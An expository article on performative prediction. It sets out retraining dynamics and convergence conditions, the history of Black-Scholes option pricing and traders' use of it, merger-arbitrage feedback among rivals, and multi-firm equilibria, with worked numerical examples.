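# Performative feedback among competing firms: what happens when many predictive agents act in the market they predict

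## How a deployed prediction changes the market it predicts

A prediction is performative when it changes the outcome it predicts. A bank that rates an applicant as a poor credit risk charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. A navigation service that reports a clear road sends drivers onto it, and the road fills up. In both cases, someone acts on the forecast before the outcome occurs, so the outcome depends partly on the forecast.

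Markets are prone to being changed by predictions about them, because prices and quantities depend on what people expect and do. A predictive agent is a deployed system that forecasts a market quantity and acts on the forecast, or lets others act on it, such as a program that sets hotel rates or a trading system. When several firms run such systems in one market, each firm fits its model to data that the other firms' models have helped to shape, and it is not obvious whether the market will settle, oscillate or diverge. The mechanism is easiest to see with one firm.

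Zillow, an American property website, publishes an automated estimate of each home's market value, called the Zestimate. Sale prices could track the estimate simply because it is accurate, so Yu (2020) studied shocks to the estimate that came from outside the sale itself. In records of 120,482 properties sold around Philadelphia between May 2017 and May 2019, sale prices moved in response to these shocks. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, used Zillow's updates to its algorithm in the same way. They found that listing and selling outcomes responded to the estimate, and that after a listing or a sale Zillow quickly revised its estimates for that home and comparable ones. The estimate therefore affects sale prices, which in turn affect later estimates. In Fu, Jin and Liu's simulation of this feedback loop, disturbances to the market died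 out fairly soon.

### The distribution map and retraining

Ordinary machine learning assumes that deploying a model does not change the process that generates the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption. It wrote the data distribution as a function of the model, D(θ), where θ is the model's parameters and D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once the firm deploys that model. The function D is called the distribution map. The firm usually does not know D, and can only deploy a model and observe the data that results.

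Firms respond to shifting data by retraining. They refit the model to the data observed under the current model, choosing the θ with the lowest average loss, and then deploy the result. The loss measures how badly the model does on a given data point. The new model changes the data, and the firm refits again.

The distribution map treats the market's response to each model as if no other model had been deployed before it, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. It also covers only the changes that the model causes. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call these changes performative drift and distinguish them from exogenous drift, which has any other cause, such as an aging population in the case of a hospital. A firm's records reflect both kinds of drift mixed together.

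### Two signs of feedback

Take a firm that forecasts a single number, the average price of some good. Its forecast is θ, and the price that results is

y = 10 + cθ + noise,

where the noise averages zero. The number c measures the feedback. If c is positive, a higher forecast raises the price, and the feedback is self-fulfilling. If c is negative, a higher forecast lowers the price, and the feedback is self-defeating. Fybish and Susnjak have a medical example of each. A prediction that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient dies. A prediction that a patient will soon be back in hospital can lead to follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

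The firm retrains in the simplest way there is, by setting its next forecast to the last average price. Starting from a forecast of 0, it goes through these values:

| Round | c = 0.5 | c = −0.5 | c = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 6.25 | −4.88 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 6.88 | 15.86 |
| Long run | 20 | 6.67 | ever wider swings |

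A forecast that is correct on average must satisfy θ = 10 + cθ, so θ = 10/(1 − c). This is 20 in the first column, 6.67 in the second and about 4.55 in the third. Each round multiplies the gap between the forecast and this value by c. The forecast therefore stays on one side of the value when c is positive and alternates between sides when c is negative. Whether it converges depends only on the absolute value of c, which must be less than 1. At c = −1 the forecast alternates between 0 and 10 forever, and at c = 1.2 it runs 0, 10, 22, 36.4 and keeps rising.

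The first column is in one respect the most deceptive, because the firm ends up forecasting 20 and observing 20, which makes its model look excellent. Had the firm held its forecast at 0, the average price would have stayed at 10. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, counts a prophecy as self-fulfilling only if at least some of those involved make this sort of mistake, taking their belief to reflect a reality that the belief in fact produced. His test is whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome.

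The idea is much older than machine learning. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described a sound bank that fails in 1932 because depositors hear that it is insolvent and line up for their money. In a footnote, he called a prophecy that makes itself false a "suicidal prophecy". The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that such effects rule out accurate public forecasts of the economy. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered with a model of a commodity market. In the model, a private forecast does not affect the price, but a public forecast P changes what suppliers expect and so leads to some price R(P). The forecast comes true if R(P) = P, and they showed that such a P exists whenever R is continuous and bounded. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, give a graphical proof.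 In a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1, any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal where the outcome equals the forecast.

Even when a true forecast exists, a firm may not reach it by retraining. With c = −1.2 the true forecast is 4.55, and a firm that retrains from 0 moves further away from it every round. Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster would go straight to 4.55, but Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that this requires knowing the whole function R, including how far suppliers believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in an economy with many linked markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class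 of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, from data alone, when forecasts affect only the outcomes and the outcomes lie in a bounded range. Calibrated means that outcomes match forecasts on average, both overall and within whatever groups of cases the forecaster has chosen to check. The result holds even if a small change in the forecast makes outcomes jump, but the forecaster must be allowed to randomize. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. No single forecast comes true, and a firm that keeps retraining alternates between 1 and 0. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between one half and a number slightly below it will see outcomes that average one half.

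### A stable model need not be the best one

A model that shapes its own data can be best in two senses. A performatively stable point is a model that has the lowest loss on the data it brought about, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data that *it* would bring about. In the price-forecasting example, with squared error as the loss, the two coincide because a forecast of 10/(1 − c) matches the average exactly and the spread of the noise is the same whatever the firm forecasts. They differ once the firm can gain from moving the data.

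A firm that uses predicted demand to set its price also changes that demand. Suppose demand is 12 − p at price p, and the firm wants to maximize its revenue, demand times p, minus a cost of p², which might represent the goodwill lost to high prices. Each round, the firm retrains on the last round's demand q and treats it as fixed, so it maximizes qp − p² by charging q/2. If the price starts at 0, demand is 12 and the firm charges 6. Demand then falls to 6, so the firm charges 3; demand rises to 9, so it charges 4.5. The price converges to 4, where demand is 8 and the firm again chooses a price of 4. Its payoff there is 8 × 4 − 16 = 16.

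A firm that knew the demand curve would maximize (12 − p)p − p², which is 12p − 2p². The best price is 3, and the payoff is 18.

The retraining firm had set its price at 3 earlier but moved away from it. At that price it saw demand of 9 and calculated that, if demand stayed there, a price of 4.5 would earn 9 × 4.5 − 20.25 = 20.25. Demand then dropped to 7.5 and it earned 13.5. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, explain this error by splitting the slope of the true objective into two parts. The first, q − 2p, is the gain from raising the price with demand held fixed, and retraining drives it to zero. The second, −p, is the loss from the demand that the higher price drives away, and retraining ignores it. At a price of 4 the first part is 0 and the second is −4, so the firm ought to cut its price, but retraining will not lead it to do so.

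Forecasters who sell nothing can face the same gap. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin whose bias responds to the forecast. Suppose the coin has a 60% chance of heads when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by a quarter of a point. The stable forecast is 63.3%, which matches the chance of heads it produces. Yet the forecast with the lowest squared error is 70%, under which the coin comes up heads only 65% of the time. The 70% forecast is five points too high, but it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the squared error by more than the inaccuracy adds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, in which a firm lowers its loss by pushing the data toward something it can fit better, as opposed to *learning*, in which it fits the data it has.

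A firm can easily check whether its model is stable by collecting data under the model, refitting, and seeing whether anything changes. To check whether the model is optimal, the firm would need to know how every other model would do on data that nobody has observed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a firm collects there don't contradict its model. Perdomo showed that forecasts can pass every calibration test, and so be stable, yet explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest loss of any available model.

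### When retraining settles

In the price-forecasting example, retraining converges when c lies between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues proved a more general result, in which convergence depends on three quantities.

Sensitivity, ε, is how far the distribution of the data moves per unit change in the model. This is measured with the earth mover's distance, which is how far, on average, one has to carry the grains to turn one distribution into the other if each is a heap of sand. In the example, raising θ by one shifts every price by c, so ε is the absolute value of c. Smoothness, β, is how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Curvature, μ, is how sharply the loss rises as the firm moves away from its best model. When curvature is high, a given change in the data does not shift the best model much.

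If εβ/μ is below one, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any start. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/μ, so at a ratio of one half, ten rounds remove more than 99.9% of the initial distance.

The argument is short. Take two models a distance d apart, deploy each, and compare the models that the firm would fit next.

1. The two sets of data lie at most εd apart, by the definition of sensitivity.
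2. Consider the best model for one data set. The slope of the loss is zero there. Switch to the other data set, and the slope at that same model can be at most βεd.
3. Curvature μ means that the slope grows by at least μ for each unit of distance from the minimum. A slope of at most βεd therefore puts the new minimum no further than βεd/μ away.

So one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/μ. When that ratio is below one, repeated retraining converges to the same stable point from any starting model, by Banach's fixed-point theorem. In both examples, each round multiplies the distance by exactly εβ/μ. For squared error, β and μ are both 2, and the ratio is the absolute value of c. In the pricing example, ε is 1, β is 1 and μ is 2, so the ratio is 1/2, and the successive prices 0, 6, 3 and 4.5 are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 away from the stable price.

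Perdomo and colleagues also showed that if any one of the conditions is dropped, there are problems on which retraining never settles. The surprising condition is that the loss must be curved. If it is linear in θ, the best model always sits at one end of the permitted range, and an arbitrarily small shift in the data can flip it to the other end. Izzo and colleagues found a related problem in a simulated market for five goods, where the objective was revenue, with no cost term to add curvature. When demand is treated as fixed, a higher price always looks better, so full retraining kept all five prices at the ceiling. Updating in small steps did reach the stable prices, but these brought in less revenue than the optimal ones.

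The condition guarantees convergence even in the worst case, so a firm's retraining may still converge when the condition isn't met. In a credit-scoring simulation, Perdomo and colleagues took 18,357 records of borrowers and let the simulated applicants adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining converged in a few rounds when applicants could adjust only a little, and diverged when they could adjust a lot. When the bank instead made one small correction to its model per round, the process still converged if applicants could adjust only a little, although none of the settings met the stricter cutoff that the researchers had proved for that method.

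The forecasting example shows why small steps can help. At c = −1.2, full retraining fails because it overshoots. If the firm instead moves only halfway to its newly fitted forecast each time (a step size η of 0.5), the sequence becomes 0, 5, 4.5, 4.55 and nearly settles. Smaller steps don't fix the problem at c = 1.2, where the forecast moves in the wrong direction and a smaller step only slows it down. The ratio εβ/μ is 1.2 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the sign of c.

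Using older data can also help retraining converge. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining on a mixture of data from earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. In the example with c = −1.2, a firm that gives its last two rounds equal weight predicts 0, 10, 4, 1.6, 6.64 and 5.06, and the swings eventually shrink to nothing.

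Retraining can also converge to a poor model. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the distance between stable points and optima is at most 2Lε/μ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. In the pricing example, with prices limited to between 0 and 6, this bound is 6, the entire range, while the true gap is 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a problem in which retraining converges to the worst available model whenever εβ/μ lies between one half and one. A firm in that position would see its updates shrink toward zero and have good reason to think retraining was working.

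This analysis assumes that the data depend on only one model. If a second firm enters the market with its own forecast φ, the first firm draws its data from D(θ, φ), and the price in the forecasting example becomes y = 10 + cθ + dφ + noise. The average price the first firm observes can now change even when it keeps its own model fixed, and every model it deploys changes the data its competitor will retrain on. A small c no longer guarantees that the first firm's retraining will converge, because convergence also depends on how strongly the firms affect each other's data.

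## Historical evidence: option pricing and the traders who used it

Sociologists were studying markets where many participants used models well before computer scientists defined the distribution map. The case they know best is a formula for pricing stock options, published in 1973, the year an options exchange opened in Chicago. Traders there soon began using the formula to trade against one another. Researchers can use interviews, private papers and price records from those years to examine whether a market moves toward a model once enough traders rely on it.

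The French sociologist Michel Callon started this research when he wrote in 1998 that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". He used "economics" to mean the academic discipline and every other technique that people in markets use to calculate. The word *performative* comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that someone who says "I apologize" is making an apology rather than reporting one.

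*Do Economists Make Markets?* (MacKenzie, Muniesa and Siu, 2007) illustrates Callon's claim with the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all available information, so nobody can beat the market except by luck. Researchers testing the hypothesis have fairly often found a strategy that seems to beat the market. Some of them, or traders close to them, then traded on the strategy, and once enough people did so, the extra profit shrank or disappeared, which made the hypothesis more accurate.

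MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, sorted such effects into grades. Performativity is *generic* when people in a market use a piece of economics, and *effective* when that use changes what happens. It is *Barnesian*, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, when using a model makes the market more like the model's description of it. *Counterperformativity* occurs when using a model makes the market less like that description. Under Barnesian performativity, prices move toward a fixed model, whereas the firm in the price-forecasting example kept moving its forecast toward the price.

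### What the formula takes in and gives out

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price, the strike price, on or before a set date. In an example from the Boston Fed, Intel closed at $56.75 on February 2, 1996, and the right to buy its shares at $50 until February 16 cost $7 a share. Using the option immediately would have been worth $6.75 a share, so the buyer paid another 25 cents for the chance that the price would rise over the next two weeks.

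The value of such a right depends on how much the share is likely to move. Earlier formulas also required numbers that nobody could measure well, such as the return investors expected from the share and how much they disliked risk. The economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton (not the Merton who described the bank run) found a way to avoid needing either. Someone who has sold a call loses money when the share rises, but can offset the loss by holding some of the shares and adjusting the number as the price moves. If the seller can adjust continuously and at no cost, gains and losses cancel exactly. The position then carries no risk, so it must earn the same interest as a riskless loan. If the option's price implied any other return, traders could make a certain profit without putting in any money, and their trades would push the price back.

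For a share that pays no dividend, the option price w is

w = x N(d₁) − c e^(−rT) N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(x/c) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

Here x is the share price, c the strike price, T the time left in years and r the riskless interest rate. The volatility σ is the standard deviation of the share's yearly returns, and N(d) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below d. With a $100 share, a $100 strike, three months left, 5% interest and 20% volatility, the option is worth $4.61. At 30% volatility it is worth $6.58. Traders call N(d₁) the option's delta. At 20% volatility it is 0.57, so someone who has sold an option on 100 shares would hold 57 of them to hedge.

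A trader can look up every input to the formula except the volatility, σ, because it describes how much the share will move in the future. But given an option's market price, a trader can solve the formula for the σ that would produce it, which is called the option's *implied volatility*. In the example, a price of $6.58 implies a volatility of 30%.

Black and Scholes assumed an idealized market in which share prices moved log-normally with a fixed volatility, making very large one-day moves all but impossible. They assumed that trading was free, that the interest rate was the same for borrowing and lending, and that short selling (selling borrowed shares) carried no penalty. They also assumed that people could buy and sell without moving prices, which amounts to saying that D(θ) is the same for every θ. That assumption is awkward for a formula that many traders would soon be acting on.

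### Chicago, 1973 to 1987

Before 1973, Americans traded options in a small, informal market. Black and Scholes tested their formula on trades from that market, using a broker's diaries for 1966 to 1969. They found that sellers generally received more than the formula predicted, and that the size of the gap depended on the share's volatility. Trading costs were too high for anyone to profit from the gap.

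The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on April 26, 1973, shortly before the Black-Scholes paper was published. Mathew Gladstein's securities firm had already contracted with Scholes and Merton for theoretical prices. Gladstein told MacKenzie in 1999 that he compared these with the market prices on the first day, found calls "maybe 30–40 percent overvalued", and called Scholes in a panic to say that the model was a joke. Scholes conferred with Merton and told him the model was right. Gladstein then ran down the hall to ask for more money to trade with. He and the economists saw the gap as the market's mistake and a chance to profit, and didn't think of refitting the formula to the prices.

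Most traders could not do the calculation on the floor, because they had no computers there and even a programmable calculator took seconds they could not spare. Black therefore sold printed sheets of option values and deltas. In 1975 a set covering 100 stocks, with three volatility estimates for each, cost $300 a month. Traders rolled the sheets into tight cylinders so that only the rows they needed were visible.

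Traders could quote the prices printed on a sheet, but they more often used it for *spreading*. They looked for two options on the same share, sold the one that the formula showed to be relatively expensive, and bought the relatively cheap one. Black told subscribers how many of each to trade. If a January option had a delta of 15 and an April option a delta of 30, a trader who traded two January contracts against each April contract would hold a position that hardly changed in value when the share price moved slightly.

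Spreading also moved prices. A share has only one volatility, so if the formula is correct, all options on it with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility. A graph of implied volatility against strike price should then be a flat line. Spreaders sold options that lay above the line and bought options that lay below it, which made the graph flatter.

The formula affected even traders who distrusted it. Gary Gastineau, who wrote a widely used manual for newcomers, thought it undervalued options and warned in 1975 that its use by institutions could depress and distort actual prices. Anyone could create and sell an option, and sellers who trusted the formula were willing to sell at its prices. Sellers who thought these prices too low had to match them or lose business. The firms that guaranteed traders' debts had their own reason to consult the formula, because they could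 add up a trader's deltas to get a single measure of how much the trader stood to lose if a share's price moved. Gastineau himself ended up recommending Black's sheets as the best data available to the average investor.

Meanwhile the market became more like the one Black and Scholes had assumed. The New York Stock Exchange abolished fixed commissions on May 1, 1975, and the cost of trading shares fell quickly. Pension funds began lending out their shares, which made short selling cheaper. From 1982, traders could buy or sell futures on the S&P 500 share index, which let them take a position in a large block of shares at little cost and mostly on credit. MacKenzie attributes most of these changes to new technology and the free-market politics of the time, and gives the formula a smaller, indirect role. The formula gave sellers the confidence to offer options more cheaply, the exchanges grew,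 and high volume brought costs down. It also helped with regulators, who had long suspected that options were a form of gambling. A former counsel to the Chicago exchange recalled that he never heard the word "gambling" again once the formula was in use, and he credited the formula for the change.

Mark Rubinstein, a financial economist who had also traded options in San Francisco, ran the most thorough test of how well the formula fit market prices. He used a subset of a record of nearly all the prices quoted and paid on the Chicago exchange between August 1976 and August 1978. The prices of options on the same share with the same expiry date but different strike prices typically deviated from the formula by about 2%, though some deviated much more. For options on share indexes, which began trading in 1983, the typical deviation was about 1%. In 1987 the economist Stephen Ross called option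 pricing "the most successful theory not only in finance, but in all of economics".

### After October 1987

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% of its value and futures on the S&P 500 fell 29%. If prices had moved log-normally, the probability of such a fall in the futures would have been about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. The flat line of implied volatilities disappeared after the crash and has not returned. A *skew* replaced it, in which index options that pay out after a steep fall have higher implied volatilities than the rest. Rubinstein wrote in *Implied Binomial Trees* (1994) that the Black-Scholes formula had "become increasingly unreliable over time" in the markets where one would expect it to do best.

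| Period | Evidence | Gap between prices and formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–69 | Black and Scholes, from a broker's diaries | Sellers got more than the formula value; the error varied with volatility |
| April 26, 1973 | Gladstein's recollection of the first day in Chicago | Calls 30–40% too dear |
| 1976–78 | Rubinstein, options on the same share | Typically about 2% |
| 1980s, before the crash | Rubinstein, index options | About 1% |
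| After October 1987 | Rubinstein, the same test | A lasting skew |

The 35% and 1% in the middle rows measure different things, so they should not be read as a decline. Gladstein compared market prices with values based on an estimate of volatility. In the example of the $100 share, an option selling for $6.58 is 43% overpriced for someone who expects volatility of 20%, and correctly priced for someone who expects 30%. Rubinstein avoided the estimate by choosing, for each pair of options, the volatility that made the formula fit best, and then measuring the remaining error. His test shows whether options are priced consistently with one another, so it would have shown an excellent fit even if every trader in Chicago had expected 30% volatility when the truth was 20%. His records also begin in August 1976, so they cannot be used to determine how the options of April 1973 would have done.

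Spreaders made their money by looking for such inconsistencies. MacKenzie notes that their trading strategy was essentially the same operation as the econometric test, so they were removing the deviations that economists would use to judge the formula. This is his best evidence that traders' use of the formula helped make it true, although he calls it circumstantial. The overlap also makes the good fit weak evidence that the formula was right about the shares themselves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's comparison of stable points to echo chambers applies here, since traders were testing a model on prices that its users had already corrected.

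### Was the formula simply right?

MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argued that option pricing theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it in arbitrage, not because it discovered price patterns that were already there. They rejected the account an economist can give without performativity. In that account, the formula was correct, the market was young and inefficient in 1973, and as it matured its prices went where they would have gone anyway.

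Scott Mixon, and separately Lyndon Moore and Steve Juh, found that some of the patterns, including broad features of the formula, were already present in option prices before anyone had written the formula down. MacKenzie accepts their findings and bases his argument on the sizable discrepancies that remained between those prices and the formula. He also accepts that traders could not have made just any formula come true. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published values twice as high as they should have been, traders who bought at those values would have lost money steadily, and others would have traded against them.

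In *The Scottish Verdict*, a review named after the "not proven" verdict in Scots law, Healy (2006) argues from this concession. If a wrong formula would have failed, then the actual one succeeded partly because it was a real discovery about how to price options, and talk of traders "performing" it leaves this out. Healy also argues that the thesis is trivial in the weak sense that every economic idea in use is performative, since all markets consist of people acting on shared ideas, and false in the strong sense that authority alone can make a formula true. He asks what lies between these that sociologists didn't already understand. He suggests that the formula resembled a winning trick in a game, which changes the game once somebody finds it because nobody can go on playing as before.

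MacKenzie uses the skew to answer the claim that the formula was simply right. If flat implied volatilities were the only stable way for a mature market to price options, they should have returned after 1987. The skew has lasted instead, so the earlier pattern depended at least partly on circumstances, including the use of the formula. This is a good reply to the view that the formula was always right. It is a weaker reply to the view that prices were right both times because traders learned from the crash that shares can fall by a fifth in a day. MacKenzie responds that the skew is too large for departures from log-normality to explain in full, and he and Millo see it as a collective defense against another systemic crisis. But investors willing to pay extra for protection against a crash would produce a skew whatever formula was in use.

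In *On Performativity* (2017), Brisset denies that the formula was ever self-fulfilling and takes the crash as proof that the financial world never fitted the theory behind it. His argument is stronger if we separate two things the theory describes: how option prices relate to the share price and to each other, and how share prices themselves move. Spreaders could enforce the first, but option traders did not control the far larger share market. There is little sign that share prices ever followed the log-normal model, and financial economists had known since the 1960s that extreme moves are much more common than it allows. The good fit that Rubinstein measured before the crash is therefore compatible with Brisset's view if it shows only that option prices agreed with each other. Brisset's objection does not refute MacKenzie's narrower claim that trading on the formula moved option prices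 toward it.

Santos and Rodrigues (2009) judge Callon's original thesis much as Healy does. In its strong sense, the thesis holds that economists build markets in which people behave as the theory describes, even becoming the self-interested calculators of the textbooks. Santos and Rodrigues find that this almost never happens. They note that even in Chicago, MacKenzie and Millo found traders who priced options as the theory prescribed but remained members of a community with its own norms of reciprocity and reputation. In its weak sense, the thesis holds that economics plays some part in creating markets, which is true of almost any modern market.

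Much of this dispute concerned another prominent example, the auctions of radio spectrum that the US Federal Communications Commission launched in 1994 with the help of game theorists. Mirowski and Nik-Khah wrote a critical chapter on these auctions for *Do Economists Make Markets?*, and Nik-Khah argued elsewhere that the evidence did not support the common impression that game theory had determined the format. If game theory had not determined the format, the auctions could not have made the theory true. The philosopher Francesco Guala answered that theory and experiments did help to decide between the two main designs, and that Nik-Khah's account did not undermine the performativity approach. Santos and Rodrigues think the two were arguing past each other because they meant different things by performativity. In MacKenzie's terms, Guala defended effective performativity, while Nik-Khah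 denied Barnesian performativity.

The option formula avoids some of this trouble because researchers can measure prices against it. It is also the exception among the theories that MacKenzie studied. The capital asset pricing model, which ties a share's expected return to how strongly the share moves with the market, was just as respectable and gave investors a standard way to judge fund managers. Yet Healy notes that it fit the data only fairly well and that the fit did not improve with use, so authority and wide adoption were evidently not enough to make prices follow a theory. Option traders could profit directly from each deviation from the formula, and their trades reduced the deviation.

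### Reading rivals through prices

Traders soon found that they could also use the formula to learn what other people thought. MacKenzie describes how O'Connor and Associates, one of the new options firms, ran teams of traders on several exchanges at once. A trader would signal that he could buy options on Arco, an oil company, "on a 15", meaning at a price that implied 15% volatility, while a colleague in San Francisco could buy options on another oil company on a 13. The staff upstairs could compare the two offers at a glance and tell the first trader to hold off. Implied volatility is inferred from other people's trades, and many of those people had used the same formula to decide what to pay.

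*From dissonance to resonance* (Beunza and Stark, 2012) reports on three years of observation in the derivatives trading room of a large investment bank. The study concentrated on the merger arbitrage desk, which bets on whether announced mergers will go through. The desk would work out from a share price how likely its rivals thought a merger was, which traders call *backing out*.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $30 until a buyer offers $40 a share. If the deal goes through, a share is worth $40, and if it fails, the price drops back to $30. A market price of $38 then implies an 80% chance of success, because 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 30 = 38, ignoring interest and any reward for taking risk. A trader whose own model gives 95% can buy at what looks like a bargain, or she can suspect that her rivals have seen an obstacle she missed and check her work.

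Beunza and Stark found that traders used the gap in the second way, to look for errors in their own models, and that this improved their returns. They call the gap *dissonance*. The practice fails when too many traders have overlooked the same thing. Each then looks at a price that reflects the others' oversight, finds that it agrees with her own estimate, and becomes more confident. Beunza and Stark call this *resonance*, and they use it to explain a disaster in 2001 that caught the desk they were studying. (Finance scholars speak of an arbitrage disaster when a failed deal costs merger arbitrageurs more than $500 million on their worst day.)

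The more of their error traders share, the less they can detect it by comparing their estimates with the market price. Suppose 100 traders estimate the chance that a merger succeeds, their errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the price reflects their average estimate. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel. The average is typically off by 1 point, and a trader's estimate typically differs from it by about 10 points, which gives her good reason to check her work. If 90% of the variance instead comes from something all the traders have missed, the average is typically off by 9.5 points, but a trader's estimate typically differs from it by only about 3 points, so she has less reason to check.

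In options trading, predictions can affect both the outcome and other traders' predictions. Merger arbitrage also separates these two kinds of feedback. Companies decide whether to merge with little regard to the bets, which is partly why Beunza and Stark chose the setting. The traders' predictions therefore change one another but not the outcome. A firm that checked whether its forecasts affect the outcome would find no effect, but could still be caught in a collective mistake. The three years of observation are strong evidence that traders infer others' estimates from the price and compare them with their own. The link to the losses of 2001 is less direct, because it depends on a historical reconstruction of one disaster, and some traders might have bet just as heavily without consulting the price.

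### A model chosen to make its own predictions less likely

MacKenzie and the literary theorist Bamford, writing in the New Left Review, use "counterperformativity" only for cases in which people's use of a model creates the events that contradict it. They exclude ordinary error, since markets seldom if ever behave exactly as a model describes. One possible example of counterperformativity is portfolio insurance, a hedging technique based on option theory that may have deepened the 1987 crash. A milder case comes from the efficient-market hypothesis, which helped to inspire funds that hold every share in an index. When a share joins the S&P 500, its price tends to rise, which should not happen under the hypothesis because joining gives no news about the company.

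After 1987 one institution deliberately sought such an effect. The Options Clearing Corporation guarantees the options traded on American exchanges and collects *margin*, a deposit against possible losses, from traders. If it had used a normal distribution to set margin, a single terrible day would have sharply raised its estimate of risk. For example, if 250 days of returns have a standard deviation of 1%, adding one day on which the market falls 20% raises the standard deviation to 1.6%. Margin set in proportion to it would rise 60% overnight. Traders who had just lost heavily would then need more cash, and might have to sell into a falling market to get it.

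As MacKenzie recounts, the corporation turned to a family of distributions that the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had championed in the 1960s and that financial economists had since dropped, partly because standard statistical methods break down when the variance is infinite. Because these distributions already give extreme events a high probability, the estimates and the demands for margin change only modestly when one occurs. By using a model in which crashes are common, the corporation hoped to make them rarer. This is a deliberate use of self-defeating feedback. If it worked, crashes would be rarer than the model predicted, and a firm that judged the model only by how well it forecast their frequency would be tempted to discard it. MacKenzie reports the corporation's hope but gives no evidence that crashes did become rarer.

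### The missing comparison

Interviews and documents establish that Chicago traders had the sheets, and how and when they used them. The arithmetic of spreading explains why prices would move as they did. But the formula, the exchange, lower commissions and greater competition all arrived within about a decade. Nobody can observe the same exchange without the formula, so we don't know how much of the improvement the formula caused.

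The closest comparison comes from South Africa. Moore and Juh, whose work MacKenzie cites, found that long after the formula had become standard elsewhere, options sold to small investors in Johannesburg were about as badly mispriced as those of the early twentieth century. Publishing the formula was therefore not enough to correct prices, and MacKenzie concludes that its effect depended partly on Chicago's open prices and competing market makers. The comparison cannot show how much competition would have reduced mispricing without the formula, because Johannesburg's retail market lacked that competition.

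Researchers also had an unusual advantage in Chicago, because everyone there measured prices against one public formula that stayed the same for decades. MacKenzie cautions that when traders use different models and often replace them, it is very hard to identify any one model's effect on the market. Most markets where firms run predictive agents today have this problem, since each firm keeps its model private and refits it as new data come in.

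## Mathematical results: when many retraining firms settle

To study markets where firms constantly refit private models, mathematicians can assume how strongly the firms affect one another's data and prove what follows. Their proofs show that a market can fail to settle even when each firm has too little influence to keep it from settling on its own.

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis of Perdomo and colleagues from one learner to many. In a decision-dependent game, n firms each deploy a model, and firm i then draws its data from a distribution Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ) that depends on all n models. The firms may all see the same data, as when several navigation apps observe the travel times that their combined advice produces. Or each may see its own data, as when two ride-share platforms each observe the demand for their own cars, which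 depends on both platforms' prices. In most applications, a rival's model affects a firm only through the firm's data, so the firm can retrain by finding the best model for that data, without knowing anything about its rivals.

### Stable equilibrium and Nash equilibrium

A performatively stable equilibrium is the many-firm version of a stable point. It is a set of models, one per firm, that retraining leaves unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a set of models in which no firm can gain by changing only its own model, once the effect of that change on the data is counted.

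Narang and colleagues distinguished the equilibrium reached by retraining from a Nash equilibrium by splitting the slope of each firm's loss into two parts, as Izzo and colleagues had done for a single firm. For firm i, the slope is Pᵢ + Qᵢ, where Pᵢ is the part with the data held fixed and Qᵢ is the part that comes from shifting the data. Retraining drives every Pᵢ to zero without accounting for Qᵢ, while at a Nash equilibrium the sum is zero for every firm. Neither part includes the effect of a firm's model on its rivals' losses, so neither equilibrium is necessarily good for the firms as a group.

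In a two-seller version of the pricing example, each firm's demand is 12 minus its own price, plus s times its rival's price. As before, each firm wants to maximize demand times price, minus the square of its price.

| | Price (s = 0.5) | Payoff per firm (s = 0.5) | Price (s = 0.8) | Payoff per firm (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium | 4.80 | 23.04 | 5.45 | 29.75 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.43 | 23.51 | 3.75 | 28.13 |
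| Best common price | 4.00 | 24.00 | 5.00 | 30.00 |

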